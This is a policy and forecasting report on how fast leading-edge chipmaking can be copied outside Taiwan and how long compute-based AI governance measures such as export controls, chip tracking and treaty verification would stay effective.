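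| Moderna's vaccine at Lonza | transfer to an expert | yes | 0.7 | about 1 | a few months at most |
| Airbus in Tianjin | transplant, final assembly only | yes, as majority owner | 3 | 3 | none known |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | transplant | yes, as owner | 4.5 | 4.5, for yield | 0.4 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | transplant | yes, as owner | 4.75, if on time | not yet | 1.1 |
| Intel, Arizona | established producer at home | own process | 4.5 | unclear | 1.3 |
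| Samsung, Taylor | transplant | yes, as owner | about 5, if on time | not yet | about 2 |
| Samsung in memory | entrant | at first | 1 | 6–8 | – |
| Taiwan, from the RCA licence | entrant | yes, with an old process | 1 | about 24 | – |
| Project 909 | entrant | yes, NEC staffed it | 3 | never | none |
| Rapidus | entrant | IBM, from a laboratory | 5 or more | not yet | up to 1; more for AI chips |
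| Afrigen | entrant | no | 5, for trial doses | never | – |
| C919 | entrant | foreign firms sold it parts | 14 | not yet | about 6 |
| SpaceJet | entrant | foreign firms sold it parts | never | never | cancelled 10 years late |
| SMIC at 7 nm | entrant without EUV | no, but it hired TSMC veterans | about 4 | never; lag growing | – |
| WS-10 engine | indigenisation | no | about 24 | 34, for dependable use | unknown |
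| Chinese immersion machines | indigenisation | no | 24 | not yet | unknown |

In the quickest cases, a company with a working process wanted the copy to succeed and handed the process to people who already did similar work. TSMC had a working process and wanted Arizona to succeed, but it found few experienced people there, so it sent its own employees.

The four American fabs all took between four and a half and five years, or will if they keep to their latest dates. Intel was building at home and Samsung was waiting for customers, so construction and demand seem to have determined the schedules more than the difficulty of copying a process did.

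Entrants often made their first chips quickly but then spent decades catching up, because the leader kept improving. In July 2026, TSMC reported a yield close to 90% on 256-megabit SRAM at A14, a node it plans to put into volume production in 2028. Four months later, Rapidus reportedly had no working SRAM cell at 2 nm.

Samsung is the main exception, but it sold a standard product that customers could easily switch to. Project 909 is a different kind of exception because it had plenty of help but never caught up.

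The table is good for ranking the types of replication and estimating sizes roughly, but it can't support fine distinctions. It contains few cases, many of them famous because they went very well or very badly, and some of the start dates are arbitrary.

The slippage figures also depend on which promised date they are measured from. NIST, the American agency that runs the chip subsidies, listed fab 1 for the first half of 2025 and fab 2 for 2028. Against those dates, TSMC was early with fab 1 and will probably be early with fab 2. The first promised date is a better guide for a new project, because later ones already allow for known delays.

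### Which predictions of cluster theory held

The research on learning implied that an established producer could take most of its experience abroad, and the yields in Arizona support this. Chemical suppliers waited for enough local demand, as expected, and packaging has stayed in Taiwan. Indigenisation has been slowest in both aircraft and chips.

Path dependence also implied that developing new nodes would be among the last activities to leave Taiwan. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said the company reserves land in Taiwan for its newest node because of "the need for tight integration with R&D operations". This resembles Marshall's account of ideas in the air, except that the benefit of proximity is temporary. A process benefits from nearby researchers while it is still changing, and can be transferred successfully once engineers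 have removed most of its faults.

It is too early to say whether later fabs on a site take less time. Fab 2 is supposed to start volume production much sooner after receiving its first machines than fab 1 did. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) cites a Taiwanese press report that TSMC has cut American building times from about three years to 1.5–2 years. Fab 3's 29-month wait for its first machines does not yet show such a gain. Airbus's second line in Tianjin was no faster than its first.

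The longest delays came from a lack of orders, which the theory doesn't account for. The design rules and tested circuit blocks that keep customers with TSMC work much like agglomeration economies. But they belong to a company instead of a place, so TSMC can bring them to Phoenix, while Rapidus can't gain them by choosing a good location.

### One date in full: 2 nm in Arizona

Chen says machines will start to arrive at fab 3 in September 2027. We can estimate the remaining time either from TSMC's plans, with an allowance for delays, or from what happened at fab 1.

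Fab 2 is a useful guide for the allowance. TSMC first expected it to start production about 43 months after the announcement, and the latest date is 13 months later, a 30% overrun. That falls between the overruns of about 9% at fab 1 and 38% at Intel's Arizona fab. Fabs without orders slipped much more, but fab 3 has customers. For example, AMD plans to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on the 2 nm process in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar.

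| Stage | From TSMC's plans | From fab 1's record |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to first machines | 9 months | 9 months |
| First machines to volume production | 10 months, as planned for fab 2 | 24 months |
| Slippage | 6 months (30% of 19) | already in the 24 |
| Total | 25 months | 33 months |
| Volume production | January 2029 | September 2029 |

The midpoint is May 2029, about three and a half years after 2 nm production began in Taiwan. Wei's rule of thumb gives a similar date. He told analysts in April 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build and one to two more to ramp up. Fab 3 broke ground in April 2025, so the rule gives a range from April 2028 to April 2030.

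Taiwanese law could prevent a much earlier date. In 2025 Taiwan's parliament barred TSMC from exporting its most advanced process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC starts construction its 1.6nm and 2nm-capable U.S. fab* interprets this to mean that TSMC is allowed to make 2 nm chips in America once it is producing A14 in Taiwan, by late 2028. A stricter rule or trouble with the new type of transistor, which Arizona has never made, could push the date into 2030.

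### How fast Taiwan's share could fall

Published projections agree that Taiwan's share of advanced capacity will fall, but they measure different things. Evertiq's *Taiwan's foundry capacity share projected to decline to 41%* reports an early TrendForce forecast that counts 16 and 14 nm and all smaller nodes as advanced. TrendForce (2025) published a new forecast in March, and SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025) reported different figures that December. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024), by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), counts nodes below 10 nm. Intel's website hosts a leading-edge forecast by the research firm IDC (2024).

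| Projection | What it counts | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, in Evertiq | 16/14 nm and better | 68% in 2023, 60% in 2027 | – |
| TrendForce, March 2025 | advanced nodes | 71% in 2021, 58% in 2030 | 22% in 2030 |
| TrendForce, in SemiMedia | advanced nodes | about 55% in 2030 | about 28% in 2030 |
| SIA and BCG, 2024 | below 10 nm | 69% in 2022, 47% in 2032 | 28% in 2032 |
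| IDC, 2024 | leading edge | – | 19% in 2030 |
| Taiwanese press, in TrendForce | TSMC's newest nodes only | about 70% in 2030 | about 30% in 2030 |

The two forecasts from 2024 are out of date. IDC expected the European Union to have 11% of leading-edge capacity in 2030, but Intel has since cancelled its Magdeburg project, the largest that was expected to contribute to that share. SIA and BCG made their forecast before Intel postponed its Ohio fabs to the 2030s. Most of the projections also include nodes that will be old by 2030, so they understate Taiwan's position at the most advanced nodes.

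A simple formula shows what would have to change. TSMC is the only company making leading-edge chips in Taiwan, so

Taiwan's share = s × (1 − f),

where s is TSMC's share of the world's leading-edge capacity and f is the fraction of TSMC's own capacity that lies abroad. Zeng (2026) gives TSMC's target for 3 nm as 165,000 wafers a month. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts 2 nm capacity near 90,000 by the end of 2026, though some estimates reach 140,000, and Intel's 18A fab at 40,000 at most. If Samsung has another 30,000, Taiwan has about 78% of the total.

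If TSMC keeps 80% of the world's leading-edge capacity, Taiwan's share would fall below half only if more than 37.5% of TSMC's capacity were abroad. TSMC has promised to put 30% of its newest capacity in Arizona, which would leave Taiwan with 56% of the world's total. With 30% abroad, Taiwan would fall below half only if rivals grew enough to push TSMC's share below about 71%.

Arizona is unlikely to reach the 30% share that the Taiwanese press expects by 2030. Borecraft gives a growth rate of 70% a year for TSMC's 2 nm family through 2028, which would raise capacity from 90,000 wafers a month to about 260,000, most of it in Taiwan. Arizona would then need about 110,000 wafers a month to reach 30%. By 2030 it will probably have only fab 3, and perhaps fab 4, making these nodes. At 30,000 wafers a month each, the two fabs would have 19% of the combined capacity.

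Growth rates can also mislead because they don't show how much capacity each country started with. SemiMedia reports an IDC forecast that foundry capacity of all kinds will grow by 8.4% a year in the United States and 2.8% in Taiwan between 2025 and 2029. According to TrendForce, Taiwan had about 44% of the world's foundry capacity in 2024 and the United States had 6%. From those starting points, Taiwan would add about twice as much capacity as the United States in four years.

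### Replacing Taiwan after a sudden loss

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (SIA and BCG, 2021) estimated that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace Taiwan's foundries. It also estimated that a one-year stoppage at those foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue.

Under Wei's rule, a single fab takes at least three years, two to build it and one to ramp it up. After a sudden loss, everyone would try to build fabs at once. Replacing 255,000 leading-edge wafers a month, with about 20 EUV exposures each, would take 5.1 million exposures a month. An EUV machine that averaged 80 wafers an hour, including stoppages, would make about 58,000 exposures a month. The new fabs would therefore need almost 90 machines, and ASML sold only about 50 in 2025. At that rate, they would need nearly two years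 of ASML's entire output, while Intel and Samsung wanted machines too.

The cost has probably grown since 2021 as well. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects TSMC's $265 billion to pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, or about $22 billion each. Nine fabs of 30,000 wafers a month would cost about $200 billion at that price, and more if fabs cost more than packaging plants. Those nine fabs would replace only Taiwan's leading-edge capacity, not its older nodes or packaging plants.

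Experienced engineers might be scarcer than money. If several thousand TSMC engineers could leave Taiwan, four to six years seems a reasonable guess for restoring most leading-edge output. Without them, Samsung and Intel would have to expand their own processes and customers would have to redesign their chips, which could take six to ten years.

AI chip supply could recover sooner than phone supply because AI chips use only a small share of the world's advanced wafers, so governments could reserve surviving fabs for them. But the designs would still need to be converted for those fabs, and packaging would be scarce. South Korean memory would also be at risk, because TSMC makes the base chips for some HBM stacks on its 3 nm process.

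### What AI can speed up

Demand for AI chips is already affecting these dates. Orders led TSMC to bring fab 2 forward, and in July 2026 Wei expected demand to stay strong until 2029 or 2030.

AI could also do some of the engineering. AI Futures Project points out that EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can help write. Software also corrects the patterns on masks and interprets measurements. More capable AI systems could run automated laboratories, learn more from each result, and simulate a process well enough to replace some experiments.

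But somebody still has to make the wafers. If developing a process takes n rounds of testing and correction, the total time is

T = n × (w + a),

where w is the time a wafer spends in the fab and a is the time engineers need to analyse the result and plan the next test. Shang-Yi Chiang's teams at TSMC needed about six rounds per node. Assume that w is three months and a is six weeks.

| What AI changes | Rounds | Months in the fab per round | Months of analysis per round | Total |
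|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 27 months |
| analysis takes no time | 6 | 3 | 0 | 18 months |
| better simulation also saves two rounds | 4 | 3 | 0 | 12 months |
| test wafers also move twice as fast | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 months |

Instant analysis alone saves only a third of the time. Larger savings depend on simulations accurate enough to find faults before anyone makes a wafer. Halving the time in the fab mostly means keeping machines free so that test wafers never wait, which is expensive and works for only some wafers.

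Some faults are also too rare to find in a few tests. If a machine ruins one wafer in a thousand, engineers need to run several thousand wafers before the pattern is clear, however good their analysis. Rapidus is still behind schedule even though it already uses AI to search for causes of low yield.

Over a longer period, AI might weaken the advantage of experience. A system trained on years of machine data and repair records could teach engineers what they now learn by working alongside each other. It could also help thieves understand stolen files, and AI Futures Project notes that Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times. However, TSMC and ASML own the best data and can use AI too. AI might therefore give China its first useful EUV machine years earlier without narrowing the gap with ASML.

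Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a much larger effect in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI directing human workers could increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then take over the manual work, and factories using current technology could build copies of themselves about once a year. If that began around 2030, most forecasts for the late 2030s would be much too late.

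Chipmaking would probably be among the last industries to grow that fast, because doubling the number of fabs every year would also mean doubling the output of mirrors, lasers, photoresist and the machines that make them. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and William MacAskill treat chip production as a slower feedback loop than better software or chip designs, because it involves building new factories. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI make the related argument in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that research depends on experiments and equipment as well as thinking, so automating only the thinking gains less than many people expect.

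These arguments justify earlier dates for milestones in the 2030s. They matter little for fabs that will open before 2030, because TSMC has already fixed the designs for those fabs and is waiting for construction crews and machines.

### Urgency and new light sources

A war or a national emergency could shorten construction. By Exyte's figures, an American fab could be ready for its machines up to two years sooner if officials waived most permits and crews worked at the Taiwanese pace. Under wartime urgency, American output of synthetic rubber, made by a known process, rose from under 10,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944, with companies sharing their patents. Chipmakers would gain less, because toolmakers would have to expand before they could equip many new fabs.

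New light sources are a more distant possibility. The American company xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and pipe it to ASML's machines. This could make those machines more productive, but customers would still need ASML. Substrate, an American start-up (not the publication that helped produce the lithography forecast), is trying to replace ASML's machines with its own X-ray lithography. In China, Tsinghua University is working on a different accelerator source and has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan.

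AI Futures Project is very sceptical of all three. ASML needed ten years to get from a complete prototype to 5 nm production, and none of these projects has a complete production machine. They are unlikely to change any date before the mid-2030s.

### The forecast

The medians and ranges below are this report's own estimates, made in December 2026. Each 80% range leaves about a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. All the estimates assume that no war or blockade closes Taiwan's fabs.

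| Milestone | Starting point | Adjustments | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm volume production in Arizona | January to September 2029, from the worked sum | none | May 2029 | autumn 2028 to end of 2030 |
| TSMC node lag under one year at any site outside Taiwan | 2034, if the lag falls by a year with each node | +4 years for research staying in Taiwan and for export rules | 2038 | 2032 to after 2050 |
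| Taiwan makes less than half of leading-edge logic | 2032, from SIA and BCG | +2 for Intel's lost fabs, +2 for counting only the newest nodes | 2036 | 2031 to after 2045 |
| A firm other than TSMC makes 2 nm AI chips in volume outside Taiwan and South Korea | mid-2028, from Tesla's plan for Samsung's fab in Taylor | +6 months for typical slippage, +6 for Samsung's yields | mid-2029 | mid-2028 to 2033 |
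| Chinese immersion DUV at commercial scale | 2035, from ASML's history | −3 for customers already waiting, −1 for AI, +1 for imported parts | 2032 | 2029 to 2038 |
| Chinese EUV at commercial scale | 2039, from ASML's history | −1 for state money, −2 for AI, +1 for weaker suppliers | 2037 | 2032 to 2047 |

The adjustments are judgements, and someone else could reasonably double or halve most of them. The errors are also likely to be related. If AI transforms manufacturing in the early 2030s, both forecast dates for China will be too late, while a long slump in demand for AI chips would delay most of the fabs.

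The node-lag milestone covers only TSMC's own processes, because Intel and Samsung introduced 2 nm at about the same time as TSMC. It also excludes minor versions of a node, such as A13, which a fab that already makes A14 could adopt quickly. TSMC's lag in Arizona was four and a half years for the 5 nm generation and should be about three and a half for 2 nm. If it fell by a year with each new node, it would drop below one year around 2034. But TSMC would then have to start a process abroad while its researchers in Taiwan were still changing it, which it has so far avoided. The upper end of the range allows for the possibility that this never happens.

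For Taiwan's share, "leading edge" means the two newest generations in volume production at the time. Past trends suggest a similar date. TrendForce put Taiwan's share at 71% in 2021 and 68% in 2023, and if it kept falling by 1.5 points a year, it would reach 50% in 2035. The main reason to expect a later date is that TSMC is expanding in Taiwan, and Wallstreetcn reports that its 2 nm capacity should more than double in 2027.

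The milestone for TSMC's rivals requires at least 100,000 AI processors a year. Tesla's AI6 is the most likely product to reach it, because it has a signed contract, a nearly finished fab and an eager customer. Intel could reach it first if its new 18A-P customer is making an AI chip. In TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years ahead. On that schedule, a customer that signed with Intel in November 2026 would have chips between late 2028 and late 2029. Rapidus is unlikely to be first. If the milestone required data-centre processors of about 8 cm², the median forecast would be closer to 2031, since neither Intel nor Samsung has shown good yields on chips of that size.

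Immersion DUV reaches commercial scale when Chinese-built machines, even with some foreign parts, print most layers on at least 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. At 50 exposures per wafer, this would take about 13 machines running at the speed Aishengna would need to show. China could have that many by the end of 2027. The median forecast for commercial scale is five years later because the machines are still unproven in multipatterning.

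The EUV milestone requires 10,000 wafers a month at 5 nm or better, printed on Chinese-built machines. This report's median of 2037 is near the early end of AI Futures Project's range, because China may run machines that ASML's customers would have rejected as unprofitable. It is still far later than Metaculus forecasters expect. This report's range implies about a 15% chance before 2033, while they give an easier milestone an 87% chance.

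## What the timing means for governing AI through chips

Governments that want to slow, inspect or steer AI development would usually do it by controlling computing power. This works well only while few companies can make advanced chips and the machines used to produce them. How long it stays useful therefore depends on the dates forecast above, and how much that matters depends on when advanced AI arrives.

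### Why chips and not software

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest of these to govern. Algorithms are easy to copy and can't be recalled afterwards. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are hard to count, and their civil liberties rightly limit how far a government can control them.

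Chips have four properties that help a regulator. They are detectable, because training a large AI model takes thousands of them in a data centre that draws a lot of power. Only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. They are excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up how fast each type of chip runs. And their supply is concentrated in a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

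Counting chips is useful because it puts a limit on what their owner can train. The number of calculations in a training run is

C = N × P × u × t,

where N is the number of chips, P the calculations each can do per second, u the fraction of that speed the developer achieves, and t the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100 does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40% of full speed, they would do about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations, some 17 times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

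The argument is strongest for training. A finished model can run on few chips, so a thief can use a stolen copy almost anywhere. Some specialised models, in biology for example, could also be dangerous even with little computing power. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls could threaten privacy, expose trade secrets and give a few governments or companies too much power. They recommend exempting small-scale computing, and they disagree among themselves about which controls would be desirable.

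### Four ways to use the concentration

| Use | What has to be concentrated | Effect of new fabs in allied countries | Effect of Chinese indigenisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying tools | toolmaking, above all lithography | almost none, since the new fabs need the same machines | ends it for China |
| Denying chips | design and production of the best AI chips | more governments have to cooperate | ends it for China, gradually |
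| Tracking chips or building in checks | chip design | little | Chinese chips escape unless China adopts the checks |
| Counting chips under a treaty | fabs, which must be few enough to inspect | more sites and more parties | makes China an essential party |

Cutting off the supply of chipmaking tools works slowly, because fabs keep the machines they already have. Cutting off the supply of chips works sooner, but chips are small and there are millions of them, so they are much easier to smuggle than a machine that needs its maker's engineers to install it.

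To track a chip, a server can send it a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measure how long the answer takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 km from the server. A server in Ireland could use this to confirm that a chip sold there isn't in Beijing, though a slow answer wouldn't show where the chip is.

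Stronger checks would change what a chip can do. Sastry and colleagues discuss limiting how many chips can connect to each other, letting a regulator disable chips remotely, and requiring several parties to approve a large training run. Designers would have to add most of these checks years before the chips reach customers, and engineers with access to a chip can try to disable them.

A treaty would need less control over suppliers but better information. A fab that hid 1,000 wafers a month, or 0.6% of TSMC's target for 3 nm, could make about 350,000 AI processors a year from them. This assumes 29 good processors per wafer, the yield for large chips with 0.1 defects per cm². Inspectors would therefore have to check records closely, and should also count packages and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

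### Taiwan's leverage

TSMC's fabs give Taiwan influence in Washington and Beijing. Some Taiwanese call the industry a "silicon shield". They hope the United States would defend the island to protect its chip supply and that China would hesitate to attack for fear of losing its own. The second hope has weakened because US rules already stop TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

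Fabs in Arizona will slowly reduce American dependence on Taiwan. The Phoenix fabs will probably start 2 nm production in 2029, and Taiwan will probably still have more than half of leading-edge capacity until about 2036. If the United States lost access to Taiwan in 2030, it would have some advanced chips, but far fewer than American companies want.

Taiwan can also use its chips as a bargaining tool. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there, and suspended them within days when South Africa asked for talks. Trying this on the United States, which sells Taiwan its weapons, would be much riskier.

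Moving production to America adds fairly little to US legal power, because the United States already claims control over goods made abroad with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. It used this rule to cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. A fab in Phoenix does give American inspectors physical access without another government's permission, even during a blockade of Taiwan.

A treaty could cover chip production in the United States and Japan more easily than production in Taiwan, because China would object to Taiwan signing as a state. That problem could be solved, since international inspectors check Taiwan's nuclear sites under arrangements that involve the United States. But as leading-edge fabs spread to more countries, more governments have to agree, and any that refuses could attract customers who dislike the rules.

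Fabs in Arizona, Hokkaido and Texas would still need ASML's EUV machines as much as fabs in Taiwan do. As Taiwan's share of manufacturing falls, the Netherlands, where ASML is based, therefore becomes more important to any plan for governing AI through chips. Indigenisation, by contrast, frees one state from the whole group of foreign suppliers but leaves every other state as dependent on them as before.

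### What weakens control before any new fab does

A rival that can't buy the best chips can use more of the older ones and pay for the extra electricity. By Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. If one developer could connect all of Huawei's chips and run them for 100 days at 40% of full speed, it could do about 150 times as many calculations as were estimated to have been used to train GPT-4. Denying China the best chips limits how many experiments Chinese companies can run, how many users they can serve and how quickly they can follow the leaders, but it can't keep them from training large models.

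Better algorithms shorten the delay. Suppose a follower has 1/R of a leader's computing power, and the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year. The follower can match the leader's present model after

t = ln R / ln g

years. With R = 25 and g = 3, that is about 2.9 years. If the follower's own computing power also doubles every year, g is effectively 6 and the delay falls to 1.8 years. By then the leader will have moved on, so controls can preserve a lead even though they can't keep any particular ability out of reach.

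Existing chips cause a similar problem for built-in checks. If the world's stock of AI computing power doubled every year and all new chips had checks from the start of 2028, unchecked chips would provide only an eighth of the total by the start of 2031. But if the computing power needed to train a given model also fell by two-thirds each year, those old chips could train 27 times as many such models as they could at the start of 2028. Checks would therefore reveal most new activity, but the old chips would still be dangerous.

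Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December that computers with its chips are also reaching China illegally (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). That week Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for government audits. Such tracking can start long before anybody redesigns a chip, but smugglers are the customers least likely to install the software honestly.

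Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres, often legally. This makes it harder to deny them advanced computing power, but it can make oversight easier, because a data centre's owner can see who its customers are and cut them off, while nobody outside China can switch off chips located there.

Governments can also undo a chip ban in a day by changing their policy, even if SMIC makes no progress. The Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, an improved H100 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

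### How long each use lasts

The technical limits are easier to estimate than the political ones. The limits for tools follow from the forecasts for Chinese lithography. For chips, a reasonable threshold is when Chinese companies produce a quarter as much AI computing power a year as Nvidia. Huawei produces about 4% as much. If Chinese output started at that level and grew by 25% a year relative to Nvidia's, it would reach a quarter in about eight years, or around 2035.

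Tracking and built-in checks should stay effective longer outside China, because most buyers will have no good alternative to American-designed chips. If Chinese exporters needed three years after China's first commercial EUV production to offer one, it would arrive around 2040. This is the least certain of the estimates.

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By this he means a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a harder milestone, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives this century,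 the median expert forecast 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The different definitions explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

| Use | Works until about | 80% range | If advanced AI arrives by the end of 2027 | If it arrives in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denying immersion machines to China | 2032 | 2029–2038 | still works, but new bans come too late | almost certainly over |
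| Denying EUV machines to China | 2037 | 2032–2047 | still works | probably over |
| Denying AI chips to China | 2035 | 2030 to after 2045 | works, with leaks | probably over |
| Tracking and checks outside China | 2040 | 2033 to after 2050 | covers few chips | uncertain |
| Counting chips under a treaty | no technical end while chips need large fabs | – | needs a very fast agreement | possible if China takes part |

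The end dates mark when a use starts to lose most of its effect, though some would remain. The threshold in the forecast for Chinese EUV is only 10,000 wafers a month, about 6% of TSMC's target for 3 nm. At that level, China would still need many more machines to match its rivals' output.

If Legg is right, building new fabs will hardly affect who reaches advanced AI first. Rapidus and TSMC's third Arizona fab will be too late, and so will new limits on chipmaking tools. A lithography machine that reached a Chinese fab in January 2027 might take six months to install and qualify. JP Morgan estimates that making and packaging a chip takes eight months, so the machine's first AI chips would be ready in March 2028. Governments that expect advanced AI this soon should care most about the chips already in data centres and those leaving factories now.

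Denying China chipmaking tools is most useful if advanced AI arrives between about 2029 and the late 2030s. During that period, China would have far fewer chips than if it had been able to buy the machines, and it probably still wouldn't have replaced ASML. If advanced AI arrives around 2050, the expert median, every form of denial will probably have stopped working, and governments would need an agreement that includes China. The panel gave its answers in April and May 2026, and AI has advanced quickly since, so planning only for 2050 would be unwise.

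These dates also affect when to negotiate. China has more reason to accept limits on chips while it is short of them, because it could get benefits such as legal access to foreign chips in return. Once it makes its own, other countries will have less to offer. But scarcity doesn't guarantee a deal, because a government under pressure may distrust an agreement that locks in its disadvantage.

### Whether controls shorten their own life

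Critics argue that export controls create the competitors they are meant to prevent. Their best historical evidence comes from the Napoleonic Wars, which cut off much of the trade between Britain and France. Britain led the world in mechanised cotton spinning, and French spinners had struggled to compete with its cheap yarn.

*Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász 2018) studies this episode. Smugglers rerouted British goods during the blockade, many of them through southern Europe, so the cost of reaching northern France rose much more than the cost of reaching the south. The north gained more spinning machines, as expected if protection from imports encouraged mechanisation. The areas that gained capacity because of the blockade still had more mechanised spinning decades after trade resumed, and they had higher industrial output per person until the second half of the nineteenth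 century.

The comparison within one country is persuasive because national policies and the general course of the war affected both regions. It shows that a few years without a stronger foreign competitor can establish an industry that lasts. Something similar has happened to Chinese toolmakers, whose share of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years. After Huawei lost access to TSMC in September 2020, it turned to supporting domestic equipment makers, and the toolmaker SiCarrier was founded the next year for that purpose, according to AI Futures Project.

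But French spinners needed only protection from British competition, because they could already get the technology. Although Britain restricted machinery exports, the machines were simple enough for skilled mechanics to copy. China's chipmakers have lost competitors and suppliers at the same time. A ban on Nvidia's chips resembles the Napoleonic blockade, since it sends customers to Huawei. A ban on ASML's machines sends customers to Chinese lithography firms but also makes it harder for SMIC to produce Huawei's chips.

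China also wanted chip independence before the export controls. In 2014 it published a national plan for its chip industry and created a state investment fund, the Big Fund. Made in China 2025, published in 2015, set the goal of producing EUV machines domestically, four years before the Netherlands blocked an EUV sale to SMIC. The Big Fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. Funding was therefore growing before the broad American rules of 2022, although the largest increase came after them.

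China has made more progress in etching and deposition, where its firms could still buy many foreign machines, than in EUV lithography, where they could buy none. This is the hardest case for the critics to explain, because if being cut off were enough to produce a substitute, China should have made the most progress in EUV. EUV is also much harder to develop, so the comparison doesn't prove that controls have no effect, but it does suggest that difficulty matters more than motivation.

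The controls probably make Chinese alternatives arrive sooner, with a larger effect in etching than in lithography. They may bring Chinese immersion lithography machines forward by a few years, because they gave SMIC a reason to test domestic machines that Chinese fabs had avoided.

Still, an export control can be worth using even if it pushes China to replace the banned technology sooner. Suppose the EUV ban leads China to build its own machines by 2037 instead of 2042. A government that expects the decisive years of AI to be around 2030 gets the full benefit of the ban, because China would still lack the machines then. A government that expects those years to be around 2040 would have done better to keep selling and save the threat of a ban for later, provided it was willing to carry it out. Much of the disagreement over whether export controls backfire is therefore about when advanced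 AI will arrive.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would test both arguments. American toolmakers can't service machines at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. The act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other allies a deadline to adopt controls as strict as the American ones. If a country missed the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's companies, on the grounds that their machines contain American technology.

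The MATCH Act entered the House on 2 April 2026 and passed the Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). Its first version would have banned sales of several more types of machine to all of China (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). After industry and allies protested, its sponsor dropped many of these bans but kept the one on immersion DUV (Reuters, *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, 2026). The sponsor then offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Baumgartner, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

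| Provision | First version, April | Amendment, June | Reports in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 | 150 days |
| Sales to advanced Chinese fabs | refused | refused in most cases | restricted |
| Servicing machines there | refused | needs a licence | needs US permission |
| Chinese toolmakers | cut off from foreign parts | parts refused in most cases | not reported |
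| Expiry | after 5 years | after 5 years | not reported |

The countrywide ban is meant to close a gap in rules that name particular companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, who leads the effort in the Senate, argued that Beijing uses front companies to get around such rules (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). Huawei's use of Sophgo to place orders at TSMC supports his point. But both texts would exempt existing foreign-owned plants, so Samsung, for example, could keep equipping its memory fab in Xi'an.

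Under both texts, a machine counts as a chokepoint if China can't make a comparable one in high volume, and some listed machines count automatically. So in principle, the controls could cover fewer machines as Chinese toolmakers improve. The five-year limit is also a reason to doubt ChinaTalk's description of the controls as close to permanent. If the Act became law in early 2027 with that limit, it would expire in early 2032, around the time Chinese immersion machines will probably reach commercial scale.

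The likely damage from a servicing ban is disputed. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year. However, ASML and Tokyo Electron's engineers in China are mostly Chinese, and fabs could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in a DUV machine wear out, and most replacements come from ASML's Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton, though a Chinese company, RSLaser, might supply some. If the US government required licences instead of banning servicing outright, the effect would depend on how many it granted.

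The critics' case is strongest for etching and deposition. Chinese machines already do much of this work, so forcing Tokyo Electron out would give Naura and AMEC more orders and experience while hurting the fabs less than losing other foreign tools would. For immersion lithography, the ban would push SMIC and CXMT to use Aishengna's machines, which need that use to improve.

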